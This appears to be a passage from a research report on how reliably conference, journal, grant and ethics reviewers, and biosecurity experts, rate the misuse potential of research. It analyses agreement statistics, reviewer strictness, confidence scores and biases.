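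The earlier part of the decline in reliability happened because papers' ratings became more alike, not because reviewers disagreed more. Between 2023 and 2025, when the scale stayed the same, the variance among ratings of one paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell faster, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers got clearly high ratings and more were rated near the acceptance line. Reliability is the share of total variance that comes from differences between papers, so it fell from 0.73 / 3.00, or 0.24, to 0.49 / 2.54, or 0.19.

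### Journals and grants

Reviewers outside ML also show low agreement. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 journal manuscripts. The average single-rater reliability was 0.34 when they allowed the true value to differ between studies and 0.23 when they assumed one value for all. The average kappa was 0.17. They found less agreement in larger studies and concluded that studies reporting high agreement are less credible. For planning, 0.34 is therefore an optimistic figure.

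Readers of published papers don't agree much more than reviewers of manuscripts. F1000Prime was a service in which senior biomedical scientists recommended papers as good, very good or exceptional. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (Bornmann, 2014) examined 14,476 papers that had exactly two recommendations. The two ratings matched for 51 per cent of the papers, and single-rater reliability was 0.21, although the second scientist could see what the first had written. The narrow scale probably lowered the reliability, since nobody could give a bad rating.

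These ratings were still related to citations. Of the papers that someone had rated good, 41 per cent were among the most-cited tenth in their field and year, compared with 57 per cent of those rated very good and 70 per cent of those rated exceptional. The gaps shrank a good deal once Bornmann accounted for the journal. Ratings can still be useful for describing large groups of papers even when they are too noisy to decide on a single paper.

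Some of the largest datasets on reviewer agreement come from grant review. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found single-rater reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29 in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It cites earlier figures of 0.17 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund. The review article *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists three more estimates, all between 0.19 and 0.23.

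The most discouraging result comes from a reconstruction of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process. Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). In slides about this line of work, Carnes and Pier reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 among individual reviewers (*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, 2017).

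A few studies find higher agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among experts rating European fellowship proposals, and suggests that strong proposals and high scores may explain some of it. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* finds substantial agreement among the referees of a German journal, but only when measured with an alternative to the usual kappa, and only on acceptance. Raters who give nearly everything a high score will agree most of the time, and so will reviewers who rarely see any misuse potential.

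### From quality to misuse

Ordinary reviewers' ratings of paper quality have a single-rater reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and the latest ICLR figure is lower. There are reasons to think misuse ratings could be either more or less reliable.

The main reason to expect lower agreement is that dangerous papers are rare. If 1 per cent of submissions deserve a 4 on a five-point misuse scale, the rest deserve a 1, and each reviewer's errors have a variance of 1, then the variance between papers is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3², or 0.089. Single-rater reliability is therefore 0.089 / 1.089, or about 0.08. If half the papers deserved a 4, reviewers making the same errors would have a reliability of 0.69.

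Reviewers also lack expertise in misuse. Conferences match them to papers by research topic, so the reviewer of a voice-cloning paper will usually know speech synthesis but may know nothing about telephone fraud. Even matching by topic is getting harder, and the NeurIPS chairs wrote in 2025 that the existing reviewer pool may not be qualified to handle some new topics.

A misuse rating is also a forecast, because the reviewer has to guess what criminals or governments want, what they can already do and whether they will read the paper. Reviewers have a poor record even when forecasting how their own colleagues will use a paper. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of papers accepted in 2014 and the citations those papers had collected seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Scores did predict citations among the rejected papers, so reviewers could at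 least recognise weak work.

The best reason to expect more agreement on misuse than on quality is that the extremes may be clearer. Reviewers are unlikely to see much danger in a convergence proof, and most would notice working code for breaking into computers. The familiar hazards also fall into only a few kinds, such as surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, while a paper can be good or bad in countless ways. Reviewers seem to agree more about some extremes than others. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. Some of that gap could arise because poor applications were more common.

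Unanimous agreement can also make a case look clearer to reviewers than it is. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers on which the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

Reliability depends heavily on how consistently reviewers give harmless papers the lowest score. In the example where 1 per cent of papers are dangerous, suppose reviewers scored those papers as erratically as before but gave harmless papers a 2 only about one time in nine and a 1 otherwise. Single-rater reliability would rise from 0.08 to more than 0.4. Most of that gain disappears if reviewers occasionally give a harmless paper a 3 or a 4 because its topic sounds alarming. The NeurIPS flags suggest that they would, since many flagged papers had no apparent ethical issue.

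If ordinary reviewers rate every submission for misuse potential, a reasonable planning figure for single-rater reliability is 0.1 to 0.2. This is a guess from related evidence. The kappa for individual ethics flags, perhaps 0.02, would justify a lower figure, but many reviewers probably never considered the ethics box. A compulsory rating would at least make them think about misuse.

### How many raters it would take

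Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability $R$:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

The table uses the conventional thresholds of 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones.

| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Raters needed for 0.67 | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 19 | 36 |
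| 0.16 (ICLR 2027) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.34 (journals, higher estimate) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 4 | 8 |

A conference paper usually gets three to five reviewers. At a single-rater reliability of 0.2, their average rating would have a reliability between 0.43 and 0.56, well below the thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80. Three to five reviewers would pass 0.67 only in the most optimistic row, and would not reach 0.80 in any row. Hesselberg and colleagues found that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, but had between three and five on average.

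With ICML 2026's submissions and reviewers, getting sixteen ratings for every paper would require each reviewer to rate 22 papers for misuse potential, on top of the handful they review in full. Extra reviews also bring diminishing returns. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that raising the average number of reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 from 3.09 to 3.9 would take about 33,000 more reviews, or some fifty working years. In their simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that truly ranked in the top 32 per cent only from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent.

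It makes more sense to collect extra ratings only for papers that have raised a concern. That would cut the work and should also raise reliability, because hazardous papers would make up a larger share of those rated. In the earlier example of a 20,000-paper conference, reviewers flagged 714 papers, about one in six of them hazardous. If the hazardous papers deserved a 4 and the others a 1, and rating errors had a variance of 1, reliability would be 0.56 for a single rater and 0.79 for three, compared with 0.21 for three raters on the full set of submissions. The real gain would be smaller, because flagged harmless papers probably look more dangerous than most harmless papers. Extra ratings also can't recover a hazardous paper that nobody flagged.

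### What averaging cannot fix

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, which cancel when averaged. Reviewers with similar training will share some errors, and these raise the estimated reliability just as a real property of the paper would. Suppose 10 per cent of the variance in misuse ratings comes from the real danger, 10 per cent from a misconception that all the reviewers hold (that anything involving faces is dangerous, say) and 80 per cent from individual noise. Two reviewers' ratings then have a correlation of 0.2, and the average of sixteen reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.8. But only 40 per cent of the variance in that average comes from the real danger, and adding more reviewers could not raise this share above 50 per cent. An organiser who measured only agreement could not detect the misconception.

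Cortes and Lawrence suggest that when errors are unavoidable, some variation between committees may be better than making the same mistake every time, because it keeps one kind of paper from always being rejected.

Language models could make reviewers' errors more similar. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors over more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely machine-written. Reviewers who ask the same model about the same paper may submit nearly the same opinion. Their ratings would then agree more than those of reviewers working alone, and the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate how much the extra ratings add.

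Averaging also treats a rating far from the others as noise, but sometimes it is the only informed one. Suppose two reviewers of a voice-cloning paper rate its misuse potential 1, while a third opens the code, finds that it can imitate a stranger from a few seconds of audio, and gives a 4. The average is 2, the same as if all three had seen a slight risk. In 2021, some NeurIPS committees reviewing the same paper disagreed because only one had noticed a serious flaw. Adding more reviewers like those who missed it would have moved the average further from the right answer.

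## Strictness, confidence and bias in individual ratings

A reviewer may give a paper a 4 for misuse potential because they have found a real danger or because they rate most papers highly. An organiser can't tell which from the average of three ratings. They also can't tell whether a reviewer who felt sure was right, or whether the authors' fame or a dislike of the paper influenced the rating. Here too, most of the research concerns ratings of paper quality.

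### Strict and lenient reviewers

The usual model of strictness splits each rating into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the rating reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$, $f_i$ is the paper's level, $b_j$ is the reviewer's strictness, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise, which includes any opinion of that paper that other reviewers don't share. When rating misuse potential, a strict reviewer sees more danger and so gives higher ratings. Suppose two reviewers rate the same five papers from 1 to 5, without noise.

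| Paper | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence proof | 1 | 2 |
| Image compression | 1 | 2 |
| Recommender system | 2 | 3 |
| Voice cloning | 3 | 4 |
| Agent that breaks into computers | 4 | 5 |

Reviewers A and B put the papers in the same order, but B always rates them one point higher. If every paper rated 4 or higher went to an ethics reviewer, A would send one paper and B would send two. The organiser can see the difference here and subtract it. At a real conference, though, A and B would mostly read different papers, so B's average of 3.2 could mean either that B is strict or that B's papers were more dangerous.

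An organiser can instead estimate a reviewer's strictness by comparing their ratings with those of the other reviewers of the same papers, but five papers are too few for a good estimate. In the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS 2014, strictness had a variance of 0.24 and individual opinion a variance of 1.27. With three reviewers per paper, the gap between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two has an error variance of 1.27 + (0.24 + 1.27) / 2, or about 2.03. Averaging over five papers reduces this to about 0.41, which is still larger than the 0.24 the organiser is trying to remove, so subtracting the raw estimate would make the ratings worse.

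A better correction shrinks the strictness estimate to allow for its error. It would remove 37 per cent of the variance due to strictness (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.41)) and raise single-rater reliability from 0.46 to 0.47. Even a perfect correction would raise it only to 0.50.

Experience at conferences fits this arithmetic. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a program chair of ICML 2012, who tried adjusting scores for each reviewer and "generally found it significantly harmful". *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2023 neuroscience conference where 589 authors rated 527 abstracts, about eight each. The correlation between two reviewers was 0.16, and none of four common adjustments raised it to 0.19.

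Strictness could matter more for misuse than for quality, because reviewers have less practice at rating misuse. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) asked people to rate the quality of NeurIPS 2022 reviews, which is also an unfamiliar task. Among raters who weren't the paper's authors, the variance due to strictness was 0.43 to 0.46 times the variance due to real differences in quality, compared with 0.19 times for the 2014 paper scores.

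### Why rare high ratings make correction harder

If 1 per cent of papers are dangerous, about 95 per cent of reviewers with five papers will see no dangerous ones, so most reviewers will give five ratings of 1 or 2. If one of them would rate a dangerous paper 5 and another would rate it 2, their ratings of harmless papers won't reveal the difference, and the correction will treat them as equally strict.

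The correction can also lower a correct rating. Suppose a reviewer gives four harmless papers a 1 and a dangerous paper a 4, while the other reviewers miss the danger and give all five papers a 1. The first reviewer's ratings are 0.6 higher on average, so subtracting the full gap would lower the 4 to 3.4, below the cut-off for ethics review.

More sophisticated methods have the same problems. In *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021) look for the paper levels and reviewer scoring habits that best fit all the scores together. They simulated 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers with five papers each, and tried to pick the best tenth of the papers. With some noise in the scores, simple averaging found 39 per cent of them and the new method 80 per cent. But the simulated reviewers differed enormously in strictness, and noise made up only about 15 per cent of the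 variance in how they perceived a paper's quality, compared with about half in the NeurIPS model. On real grades that students in Hamburg gave each other's homework, the new method picked the top half with 82.2 per cent precision, against 80.9 per cent for averaging. Three other corrections did slightly worse than averaging.

Wang and Shah ask how much organisers can learn from scores without assuming anything about reviewers' habits except that each gives better papers higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers. No fixed rule for picking the better paper beats a coin toss in every possible case. A partly random rule does. It picks the higher-scored paper with probability

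$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the scores and $w$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. With $w(d) = d/(1+d)$, a gap of 3 points would lead the rule to pick the higher-scored paper 87.5 per cent of the time. This shows that scores carry more information than rankings, but a guarantee of beating a coin toss is far too weak to justify withholding someone's code.

Asking reviewers to rank their papers removes differences in strictness, since A and B would submit identical lists. Ranking is also quicker. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) estimates that a researcher needs about an hour to sort ten short summaries and about 15 minutes to score one. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) combines the two approaches in a model where reviewers score each paper and then adjust the scores to match their order of preference. But a ranking by misuse potential doesn't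 show whether the top paper is dangerous, because one paper would come first even if all of them were harmless.

### Differences between areas and chairs

Research communities can also differ in strictness. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, 53 per cent were accepted in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates and 7 per cent in the five with the lowest. The typical gap between two topics at that score was smaller, about six percentage points in 2026. The gaps may reflect good judgement by area chairs who know how to interpret their community's scores.

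If computer-security reviewers see attack code every week, they may all give it lower misuse ratings than other researchers would. Comparing them with each other would not reveal this, because they share the habit. An organiser would need some papers that both security reviewers and other researchers had rated. Tan and colleagues prove that, when ratings have no noise and scoring habits are simple, their method recovers every paper's level only if everyone is linked through a chain of reviewers or groups, each sharing at least two papers with the next.

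NeurIPS has used statistical corrections since at least 2005, according to Cortes and Lawrence. The program chairs of NeurIPS 2025 describe a process that relies on people. When reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the program chairs often looked for consensus between the area chair and the senior area chair. They accepted some papers that area chairs defended against the reviewers, and rejected some highly rated papers after area chairs found serious flaws. They also checked many of the decisions that didn't fit the scores, but didn't have time to check them all.

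This would work less well for misuse. The 199 senior area chairs oversaw 21,575 submissions, or about 108 each. If 1 per cent of submissions were dangerous, each senior area chair would see about one, and couldn't learn from one paper which area chairs are too strict.

A better remedy is to have a small panel rate many papers. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the strictness model for its grants, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) simulates its process with ten reviewers who read 80 proposals each. The errors that overwhelm an estimate of a reviewer's strictness from five papers become small with 80. A conference could have a small panel rate its flagged papers, since dangerous papers are more common among them.

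Another option is to give every rater the same few practice cases, including some dangerous ones. This would show how raters use the top of the scale, but if there were five cases and ratings were as noisy as NeurIPS scores, it would remove only about half the variance due to differences in strictness. Telling reviewers how rare the top ratings should be may not be enough. *Change the Funnel* cites a survey that found NeurIPS 2016 reserved scores of 3 or more for the best 30 per cent of papers, but reviewers gave them in nearly 60 per cent of reviews.

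### What a confidence score shows

ICLR and several language conferences have used a five-point confidence scale, on which 1 means an educated guess and 5 means the reviewer is absolutely certain and very familiar with the literature.

Reviewers who report higher confidence agree with each other more. In ICLR 2023 data, Zahorodnii and colleagues found that the correlation between scores rose from 0.24 at confidence 2 to 0.49 at confidence 5, although only 10 per cent of reviewers chose 5. Arbuzov and colleagues found a smaller difference in agreement, using scores given before any discussion. In 2023, the correlation was about 0.27 between two reviewers with confidence of 4 or 5, and about 0.20 between two with lower confidence. By 2025 these figures had fallen to 0.20 and 0.16. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one confident reviewer was about as reliable as 1.5 less confident ones in 2023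 and 1.3 in 2025.

In 2023, confident reviewers agreed more than less confident ones because they separated good papers from bad ones more clearly (a variance between papers of 0.86 against 0.50), even though their scores for the same paper varied slightly more (a variance of 2.34 against 2.02).

Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, found that confidence scores generally matched how much reviewers hedged in their written comments. The scores therefore seem to reflect how sure reviewers feel, but this doesn't show that confident reviewers are more often right. The study also found that higher confidence went with rejection, and Zahorodnii and colleagues found that better papers received less confident reviews. One explanation is that a reviewer who finds a clear mistake can be certain about it, whereas few people are certain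 that a paper is excellent.

Reviewers who know less about misuse may be more confident in their ratings. A speech researcher who has never thought about telephone fraud may give a voice-cloning paper a 1 with full confidence because they can't think of a way to misuse it. Another reviewer who has thought of a way, but isn't sure it would work, may give a 4 with low confidence. Weighting the ratings by confidence would then favour the less informed reviewer. The form could ask separately how well the reviewer knows the method and how well they know the possible crime. This would reveal the speech researcher's lack of knowledge about fraud if they recognise it, but many papers would have no reviewer who knows both.

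Reviewers' track records are an alternative to their own estimates. At the neuroscience conference, Zahorodnii and colleagues gave more weight to reviewers whose scores on other papers had been close to the other reviewers' average. This cut the squared error in predicting a paper's average score from 0.055 to 0.046. They had no measure of true quality, so the method gives more weight to reviewers who agree with the majority. In a misuse review, it could give less weight to a reviewer who regularly notices dangers that others miss.

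### Stating misuse as a probability

The review form could also ask reviewers for the probability of misuse, such as the chance that someone will use a paper's method or code in a fraud with identifiable victims within two years. Two reviewers who both write "moderate" may mean 2 per cent and 20 per cent, and giving numbers would reveal the disagreement. The form would need a separate question about severity, because a likely small fraud and an unlikely disaster call for different responses. Probability also differs from confidence, since a reviewer can be very sure that the chance is only 2 per cent.

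Probabilities would let organisers check calibration, but only if someone discovered the frauds and traced them to the papers.

It would also be very weak evidence about one reviewer. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one paper in 100 leads to misuse.

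| The reviewer always says | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0115 |

A reviewer who always says a paper poses no danger scores almost as well as one who knows the true rate of misuse, and better than one who somewhat overestimates it. A reviewer who rates five papers a year would also see only one case of misuse every 20 years on average. Organisers could learn more by asking about common outcomes that are known sooner, such as whether anyone will build a public tool from the code within six months, although such a tool wouldn't necessarily cause harm.

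### The authors' reputation

Reviewers tend to favour well-known authors when they can see who wrote a paper. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) compared reviewers at a web-search conference who could see the authors' names with reviewers who could not. Those who saw the names were significantly more likely to give a positive review to papers with a famous author (p = 0.027), from a top university (p = 0.012) or from a top company (p = 0.002). The p-values do not measure how large the advantage was.

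ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions from before and after the change and found that the scores of the most prestigious authors fell significantly. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes at the fast-growing conference caused the drop.

Hiding authors' names only partly prevents bias because many authors post their papers online before review. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found that 38 per cent of the ICLR 2026 submissions that reached a decision were already public when review began. Scores rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions for all submissions, which may partly reflect better papers, but they rose faster for the public ones. Estimates of the difference ranged from 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the lowest could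 easily be due to chance. The researchers also had five language models rate the same 600 papers with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models gave papers scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as famous rather than little-known.

Reputation could raise or lower misuse ratings. A reviewer might trust a famous laboratory to release its code responsibly, or might worry more because its methods work and many people will copy them. The authors' country could matter too, for instance if a reviewer of a surveillance paper distrusts the police there. But blinding also hides information relevant to how someone might use the work, such as an author's record of selling to security services.

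### Labels and other people's opinions

Knowing a paper's history can change how reviewers judge it. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial with 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior doctoral students, who each reviewed one of 19 papers. Reviewers who were told that a similar conference had previously rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than the others did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Experienced reviewers might react less.

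An ethics flag is a similar label, and seeing it may raise an ethics reviewer's rating of danger. An organiser could mix in some unflagged papers and ask for ratings before revealing who had flagged what. Ethics reviewers would then have more papers to read, and would eventually need to see the original concern to answer it.

Reviewers' first opinions seem to influence them less than people often assume. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 108 researchers. They compared the revised scores of reviewers who had already given a first score with the scores of a control group, designing the trial so that the two would match if first scores had no influence. They found no significant difference (p = 0.61), although a trial of this size could miss a small effect.

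Other people's opinions have a stronger influence. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The experimenters had chosen these scores at random to be higher or lower. Forty-seven per cent of the faculty changed their scores, all but one of them towards the invented scores. Some may have thought that reaching a consensus was part of their job.

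Authors can also pressure reviewers. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs noticed reviewers who raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. Collecting misuse ratings before the discussion would protect the ratings from both kinds of pressure. Reviewers should still be able to revise a rating when the authors correct a factual error, so organisers should keep both the original and the revised rating.

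### Flagging a paper because of dislike

Some of the mistaken flags at NeurIPS 2021 came from reviewers who disliked a paper, for instance because it presented its results poorly. The acceptance figures that Bengio and colleagues report are consistent with this. The conference accepted 16 per cent of flagged papers and 25.6 per cent of all papers. Authors withdrew 29 per cent of flagged papers and 20 per cent of all papers, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the remaining papers, the conference accepted about 23 per cent of those flagged and 32 per cent overall.

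Dislike is only one possible explanation. Careless authors may write weaker papers and also neglect ethics. Reviewers may have lowered their scores because of a genuine ethical concern, although the conference rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds. Flagged papers may also come from areas with low acceptance rates. At ICLR, Xu and colleagues found acceptance rates from 18 per cent for recognition to 46 per cent for radiance fields, a method for building three-dimensional scenes.

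Nearly every paper flagged in 2021 was flagged by only one reviewer, so an organiser could test these explanations with the other reviewers' scores. If the others also scored the paper low, it was probably weak or from a harshly judged area. If only the flagging reviewer scored it low, that reviewer either flagged the paper out of dislike or scored it low because of the ethical concern.

Evidence from outside ethics review suggests that dislike can bias a person's other judgements. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it, and the two reviews had similar lengths and similar ratings from other people. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought it showed a better understanding of the paper. The study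 wasn't randomised, and authors have more at stake than reviewers.

The remedy is to ask reviewers to explain specifically how the paper could lead to the harm. A reviewer who merely dislikes the writing will find it hard to give such an explanation, though a determined one could still invent it. Chairs would also have to judge the explanation by its content, not its length. In a randomised trial within the same study, adding useless text to reviews raised their average quality rating from 3.73 to 4.29.

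### Biases about danger itself

Some biases would affect judgements of danger more than judgements of quality. A reviewer can easily picture a scammer using a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money. Criminals might gain more from a method that halves the cost of running any model, but that harm is harder to picture, so reviewers may underrate it. Asking reviewers to describe a specific route to harm could make this bias worse, because a vivid story may seem more likely once they have written it down. Asking every reviewer about the same few kinds of misuse might help, but would still miss new ones.

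Hindsight is another problem when organisers test raters on old papers. Raters who recognise a method that has since become notorious will seem better at prediction than they are, because its danger now looks obvious. The test should include papers that looked equally worrying at the time but led to no misuse.

A reviewer's own field may also affect their ratings. Someone who works on voice cloning knows what is already public, but restrictions on such papers would affect their own work. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which reviewers received versions of a manuscript with the same methods but opposite results, and judged it more harshly when the results contradicted their own views. A second rater from another field would have less at stake but might not know which attacks are already easy.

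## Whether specialist reviewers agree more

Most reviewers who flag a paper for ethics review have no training in ethics, law or security. Ethics reviewers usually do, and a conference could also recruit people who know a particular danger, such as fraud or bioweapons. If specialists see the same dangers in the same papers, a conference needs fewer of them per paper and can rely more on their judgments. NeurIPS, biosecurity researchers and security conferences have produced some evidence on whether specialists agree, but the results vary widely.

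### Two ethics reviewers for each paper

NeurIPS 2021 recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper, matching them by expertise. Both reviews arrived for 202 papers. The form had a box for papers with no ethical issue, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least one reviewer ticked it for 61 per cent of these papers. In 42 per cent of those cases, the other reviewer saw an issue.

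The rest follows from those two percentages. The pair split on 0.61 × 0.42, or 26 per cent of the papers, and both saw no issue in 0.61 × 0.58, or 35 per cent. In the remaining 39 per cent, both saw an issue. They therefore agreed on 74 per cent of the papers, and the average reviewer saw an issue in 52 per cent. Kappa is

$$p_e = 0.518^2 + 0.482^2 \approx 0.501, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.744 - 0.501}{1 - 0.501} \approx 0.49$$

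With 202 papers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.61. When one ethics reviewer saw an issue, the other did too in 75 per cent of cases, while a paper flagged by one committee of ordinary reviewers that year was also flagged by the other committee in 13 per cent of cases.

The form also asked whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. For 82 per cent of the papers, at least one reviewer answered no, and in 43 per cent of those cases the other reviewer answered yes. If every reviewer answered either yes or no, the same calculation gives a much lower kappa.

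| | Is there an ethical issue? | Did the authors fail to acknowledge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 39% | 47% |
| Split | 26% | 35% |
| Both said no | 35% | 18% |
| Agreement | 74% | 65% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 54% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The second kappa may reflect the form more than the reviewers. Neither reviewer saw an issue in 35 per cent of the papers, but only 18 per cent received no complaint that the authors had failed to acknowledge one. So for at least 17 per cent of the papers, a reviewer ticked "not acknowledged" although neither reviewer had seen an issue. Those reviewers may have meant only that the paper did not discuss ethics.

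The specialists' 0.49 and the kappa of 0.11 for ordinary reviewers' flags don't show that specialists agree far more, because the two figures come from very different sets of papers. Ordinary reviewers had to find a few problems among thousands of submissions, while about half of the papers that reached the ethics reviewers had a problem.

The ethics reviewers' kappa of 0.49 at NeurIPS doesn't show that they would do better than ordinary reviewers at reviewing unscreened papers, because kappa depends on how many of the papers have an issue. Two reviewers who are each right about any paper 85 per cent of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, would have a kappa of 0.49 if half the papers had an issue. If only 3 per cent did, they would still agree on about 74 per cent of papers, but each would raise many false alarms and their kappa would fall to 0.10, almost the same as the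 ordinary reviewers' figure. Real specialists would probably make fewer mistakes on the convergence proofs that fill an unscreened pile, so their kappa would fall less.

The flagged papers also included easy cases. Almost any ethics reviewer would dismiss a flag about badly presented results, and would confirm one on a paper that collected information about people with no concern for privacy or consent. If half of the 202 papers were this clear and the reviewers always agreed on them, the reviewers would have split on 51 per cent of the other half, about as often as if they had decided by tossing coins. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the share of easy cases, but it shows how a respectable average could hide frequent disagreement on the harder papers.

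The review process also made it easier for the ethics reviewers to agree. They could usually see which kind of concern had brought the paper to them, and they joined its discussion as committee members, so a reviewer who wrote second may have read the first review. Most of the agreement also concerns consent, data and documentation, since only 52 of the 265 flagged papers had a flag for harmful applications. Specialists might well agree less about whether a stalker will use a model than about whether its authors asked people before collecting their photographs, because the first question requires a forecast.

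### Biosecurity experts and students

Biologists have directly tested how specialists judge misuse potential. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, gave the same four iGEM projects to 18 people with experience reviewing dual use research of concern (DURC) and to 49 students. iGEM is an annual competition in which teams, mostly of undergraduates, spend a summer engineering organisms. A separate group of experts helped the researchers pick projects concerning enough to deserve a review.

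| Project | Intended benefit | Possible misuse | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Insects spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria | Spreading harmful viruses in the same way | 2 of 8 |
| New amino acids | A wider range of protein designs | New toxins, or DNA orders that evade safety screening | None |
| Immune escape | A fungus that kills cockroaches more effectively | Making other pathogens deadlier | None |
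| Psilocybin | A cheaper supply for mental health research | Cheap production of an illegal drug | 1 of 8 |

Participants worked alone and rated up to four projects each. For each project, they read a packet of four to eight pages that the researchers had condensed from the team's safety form, without the team's name or iGEM's opinion of the risk. They then answered questions about how likely and how severe any harm would be, read the US government's definition of DURC, and rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Each project received ratings from 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students.

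On two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. One unusual person can produce a range that wide in such a small group, so the overall spread is a better comparison. Greene and colleagues had expected the experts' ratings to vary less than the students', because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no evidence of this (p = 0.51). A study with 18 experts could miss a modest difference but should have detected a large one.

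The experts gave lower ratings than the students, averaging 2.32 against 2.93. Much of the gap came from the psilocybin project, which the experts rated 1.80 and the students 3.50. The two groups may have understood the question differently, because an illegal drug harms its users but is hardly a weapon. Greene and colleagues also suggest that experts have seen promising projects fail more often and so expect any project to have smaller effects, good or bad. The experts also rated the projects less beneficial, although that difference was only marginally significant.

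In the strictness model, the experts were more lenient than the students, but their ratings were just as noisy. A conference that replaced students with experts would get fewer high ratings, but two experts would still disagree about as often as two students. The experts were also no more confident in their ratings, so an organiser could not have used confidence scores to identify the more experienced group.

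The disagreement went beyond these four projects. The researchers showed everyone the official definition of DURC and asked what share of current synthetic biology research has the potential to meet it. The experts' answers ranged from 3 to 100 per cent and varied significantly more than the students', although the two averages were nearly the same (46 and 48 per cent). Experts who disagree that much can't all be applying the definition in the same way.

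Participants also said which of eight risk-management measures they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project. Two experts who had read the same project agreed on 60 per cent of the measures. The average expert recommended 2.43 of the eight, or 30 per cent, and two people picking measures at random at that rate would agree on 58 per cent, so kappa is about 0.05. The experts agreed more often about modifying or stopping a project (81 per cent), mainly because few of them recommended either. They agreed 53 per cent of the time on the six milder measures.

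Specialists who give a paper the same rating may still disagree about what its authors should do. This matters for conferences because ethics reviewers mostly propose conditions. For example, two specialists may rate a voice-cloning paper the same, but one may want the authors to withhold the model and the other may want a longer section on risks. The authors' obligations would then depend on which specialist the conference assigned.

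The ratings also provide rare evidence on whether expert judgments are right, not just whether they agree. The immune-escape project had the lowest average rating of the four, and no expert wanted to stop it. iGEM now regards that project as a near miss because the team never addressed dual use, and it added new rules on such work in 2019. The experts may have been right that the fungus posed little danger, and iGEM may have been reacting to the gap in its own oversight. But if iGEM was right about the project, the experts underrated the concern it deserved.

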